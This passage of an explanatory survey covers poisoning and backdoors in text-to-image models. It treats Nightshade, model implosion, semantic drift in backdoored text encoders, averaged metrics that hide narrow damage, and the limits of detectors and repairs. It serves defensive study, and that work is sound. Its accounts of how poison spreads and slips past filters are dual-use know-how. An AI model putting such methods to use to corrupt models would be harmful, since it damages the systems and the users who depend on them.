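With 250 poisoned concepts, SD-XL did worse than AttnGAN on both measures, and with 500 it did little better than random noise. The damage extended to untargeted prompts, including "a person", "a painting" and "a seashell", even though "seashell" is far from most other concepts in the text encoder.

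The linear formula suggests how this could happen even though poisoning one concept left distant ones unharmed in Nightshade's distance experiment. Suppose, for illustration, that each poisoning shifts "seashell" by 2% of a full shift, too little to see. If 250 poisonings push in unrelated directions, their effects partly cancel, but the total still grows with the square root of their number, to 0.02 × √250, or about 0.32 of a full shift. With 500, it reaches about 0.45. The combined push also points towards no particular picture, which would fit the incoherent images. The formula describes only a single layer, however.

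Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, offer a different explanation for what they call model implosion. They treat training as an attempt to line up two maps, one of captions and one of images. Their measure of how hard this is, alignment difficulty, is

AD = (α/N) Σᵢ d(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α)/N²) Σᵢ Σₖ |d_img(xᵢ, xₖ) − d_txt(yᵢ, yₖ)|

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the embeddings of the i-th image and its caption, N is the number of pairs, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is large when images don't match their captions. The second is large when similar images have dissimilar captions, or the reverse.

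Suppose that distances are 0 within a concept and 1 between concepts. Clean data then contribute nothing to the second term. A picture of a chandelier with the caption "bird" conflicts with every real bird, which has the same caption but a different picture, and with every real chandelier, which has a matching picture but a different caption. It conflicts with no other clean pair, so poisoning one concept adds little in a large dataset, but the conflicts build up as more concepts are poisoned. Ding and colleagues prove that, for data separated in this way, an attacker can arrange the poison so that the difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts.

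Ding and colleagues conjecture that when the data become too contradictory for the model to learn, it defaults to something like a weighted average of the pictures associated with each caption, which may not resemble anything. Their experiments support the link between alignment difficulty and the quality of the trained model. But the simplified case can't explain why "seashell" fails, because clean pictures of seashells don't conflict with anything unless the poison also uses seashells. That failure can be explained only if concepts overlap inside the model, as they do in most of the evidence on spread.

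In one experiment, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 image-text pairs, with 40 poison samples per poisoned concept. As they increased the number of poisoned concepts from 100 to 500, pictures of seashells and balloons became incoherent. The cross-attention maps, which show where in the picture each word has its effect, also became incoherent. But at 500 concepts, poison made up 20,000 of the 50,000 pairs, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of poisoning more concepts from the effect of using more poisoned data.

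Whether implosion counts as a success also depends on the aim. Artists who want to penalise a company may welcome it, while *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), which studies models with many backdoors, treats it as a failure to be avoided.

### Drift in a poisoned text encoder

Shan and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both kept the text encoder fixed. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) studied backdoors in the encoder itself. In their main experiments, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they froze the denoiser. One backdoor was meant to turn pictures black and white when the prompt contained a trigger. It also damaged the model's response to ordinary requests for that style, so that without the trigger, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" gave a colour picture.

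Chen and Zhu measure this with a semantic drift score:

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_poisoned(x))

Here f_clean(x) and f_poisoned(x) are the embeddings that the clean and poisoned encoders produce for prompt x. A score of zero means the two embeddings point in the same direction.

For the black-and-white backdoor, the 120 related prompts combined 20 subjects with six descriptions, such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo". The 120 control prompts used neutral descriptions such as "close-up photo". None of the prompts contained the trigger. On average, the related prompts drifted 9.43 times as far as the controls. The ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor that blurred pictures and 1.50 for one that produced dogs.

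These ratios don't show how far the pictures changed, so Chen and Zhu also used a separate, clean copy of CLIP to measure how well pictures matched their prompts. With the black-and-white backdoor, the match fell significantly more for related prompts than for controls (t = −3.61, p < 0.001), and for some prompts it fell by a third. With the dog backdoor, related prompts and controls did not differ significantly (t = 0.21, p = 0.83).

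The evidence is weak for Chen and Zhu's argument that the dog backdoor still did serious harm to the most vulnerable prompts. At the 5% mark, the loss was 0.0261 for related prompts and 0.0229 for controls, but at the 1% mark the controls did slightly worse, at 0.0423 against 0.0415. The contrast between styles and objects is more convincing. It resembles Wei and colleagues' finding that erasing a style from a model did broader damage than erasing an object.

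To explain the pattern, Chen and Zhu approximate the drift near the backdoor's target, x₀, with a linear formula:

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + Jδ

A prompt's drift, Δf, is its poisoned embedding minus its clean one. The step from the target to a related prompt is δ, and the matrix J describes how drift changes with small steps. Training pulls prompts with the trigger towards the target and is also designed to keep ordinary prompts where they were. Chen and Zhu argue that the target therefore moves little, and that most of a related prompt's drift comes from Jδ.

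Chen and Zhu also found that, near the target, the drift varied mainly along a few directions. Suppose J doubles the part of δ along the first axis and removes the rest. Neighbours at δ = (0.3, 0) and δ = (0, 0.3) are equally far from the target, but the first drifts by an extra 0.6 and the second has no extra drift. Distance from the target therefore isn't enough to predict the damage, even inside the text encoder. But Chen and Zhu inferred the behaviour of J from the neighbours' drift, so their formula summarises the pattern they observed and doesn't predict it.

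Another result fits the weights view. When a backdoor consisted only of a new word's embedding and the encoder's weights were frozen, pictures for most related prompts hardly changed. Every prompt passes through the encoder's weights, but only prompts that contain the new word use its embedding.

### Why general averages miss the damage

Earlier work on the same kind of backdoor reported that the average match between pictures and prompts fell only slightly, from about 0.30 to 0.28. Chen and Zhu attribute the small drop to the choice of prompts, since very few captions in a general test set mention any one style.

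If 20 of 2,000 test captions ask for a black-and-white picture, and a backdoor lowers the match score for each of them by 0.10, the overall average falls by 0.001, which is too little to notice. A test made up only of black-and-white prompts would show the full 0.10 drop. FID can also hide a change that affects so few of the test images.

FID did rise sharply in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but the damage there reached even trucks and airplanes. A normal FID is fairly good evidence against such broad damage, but much weaker evidence against damage confined to one neighbourhood.

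### Checking a suspect model

A defender can instead run many prompts around each important concept, including synonyms, close varieties, look-alikes and things that usually go with it, and compare the results with those for unrelated controls. Chen and Zhu's experiments show that such dense testing can reveal damage when the tester knows which concept the backdoor targets. A company that downloads a model doesn't know the target, and it is an open question whether the method works without that knowledge. Wu and colleagues warn that attackers may choose prompts that a particular community is likely to use, so those prompts are worth testing too.

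The drift score also requires a clean copy of the same encoder. If the supplier says the encoder is unchanged, comparing the two sets of weights is enough to check. If the supplier fine-tuned it, some drift is normal, and the warning sign is drift concentrated around one concept. The score can't detect changes to the denoiser, which don't affect the embeddings. To detect those changes, the tester has to compare pictures made by the clean and suspect models from the same prompt and starting noise, as Chen and Zhu also did.

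Further training on ordinary data may not fix a poisoned model. Shan and colleagues trained a poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 on another 200,000 clean image-text pairs, and prompts for the poisoned concept still failed 84% of the time. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned model on ten pictures of a cartoon car. It learned to draw the car, but "a photo of a cat" still produced pictures with over 75% similarity to the planted image.

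Removing only the trigger may not be enough either. Chen and Zhu argue that doing so changes how the encoder treats the trigger but leaves the damaged neighbourhood as it was. They propose training the encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts while keeping related prompts close together, but they report no test of this repair. If the attacker changed only the encoder and the defender has a clean copy, restoring that copy would be simpler.

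Some indirect evidence supports repairing related concepts together. In Nightshade's experiments, clean data for related concepts made a concept harder to poison, and Wu and colleagues' corrective training helped concepts it didn't include. Neither team tested whether a defender could repair a finished model this way. Ding and colleagues found the usual defences ineffective for a model that has imploded, and they recommend going back to a version saved before the poisoning.

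### Protective poison outside the laboratory

Shan and colleagues tested several filters for removing Nightshade poison before training, and most did little. Discarding pictures with unusually high training loss caught only 47% of the poison and also flagged 10% of the clean data. Of 300 poison samples, about 159 got through, still enough to spoil the concept. A filter that checked whether pictures matched their captions also caught 47%, although it caught 89% of cruder poison with obvious mismatches.

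Newer detectors do far better. *LightShed* (2025) describes a tool that detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones. Its developers trained it on examples they made with the publicly available protection tools. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it suppresses a picture's content and amplifies the regular pattern that the alteration leaves. The tool can then remove the alteration. The University of Cambridge said the researchers hoped to alert artists to the problems with these protections.

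In the doctoral dissertation *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, Shan (2025) argues that poison still protects artists when companies can detect it, because a company that filters out the altered pictures no longer trains on them. This protection fails if the company instead cleans the pictures and trains on them, which LightShed makes possible. Shan acknowledges that protective tools are "not foolproof" and that their effect depends partly on how many people use them.

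Shan reports 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days. *Light in the darkness* (Paradowski, 2025) reports that by June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool meant to prevent the imitation of artists' styles, had together passed 8.8 million downloads. But downloads don't show how many altered pictures end up in training data, and heise online's *Like peeing in the sea* calls the effect questionable if only a few artists take part.

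Artists would need more altered pictures to poison a concept that has more clean pictures related to it. In Shan's experiments with a model trained from scratch, a successful poisoning took about 2% as many altered pictures as related clean ones, or 2,000 for a concept with 100,000 clean pictures. A film studio might manage this for one of its own characters, since it controls many of the pictures, but independent artists would find it much harder to poison "dog".

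The security researcher Florian Tramèr told Tech Monitor that better filters and new model designs will probably cope with this kind of poison. Public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial model is hard to find, and companies that discover poison in their training data have little reason to announce it.
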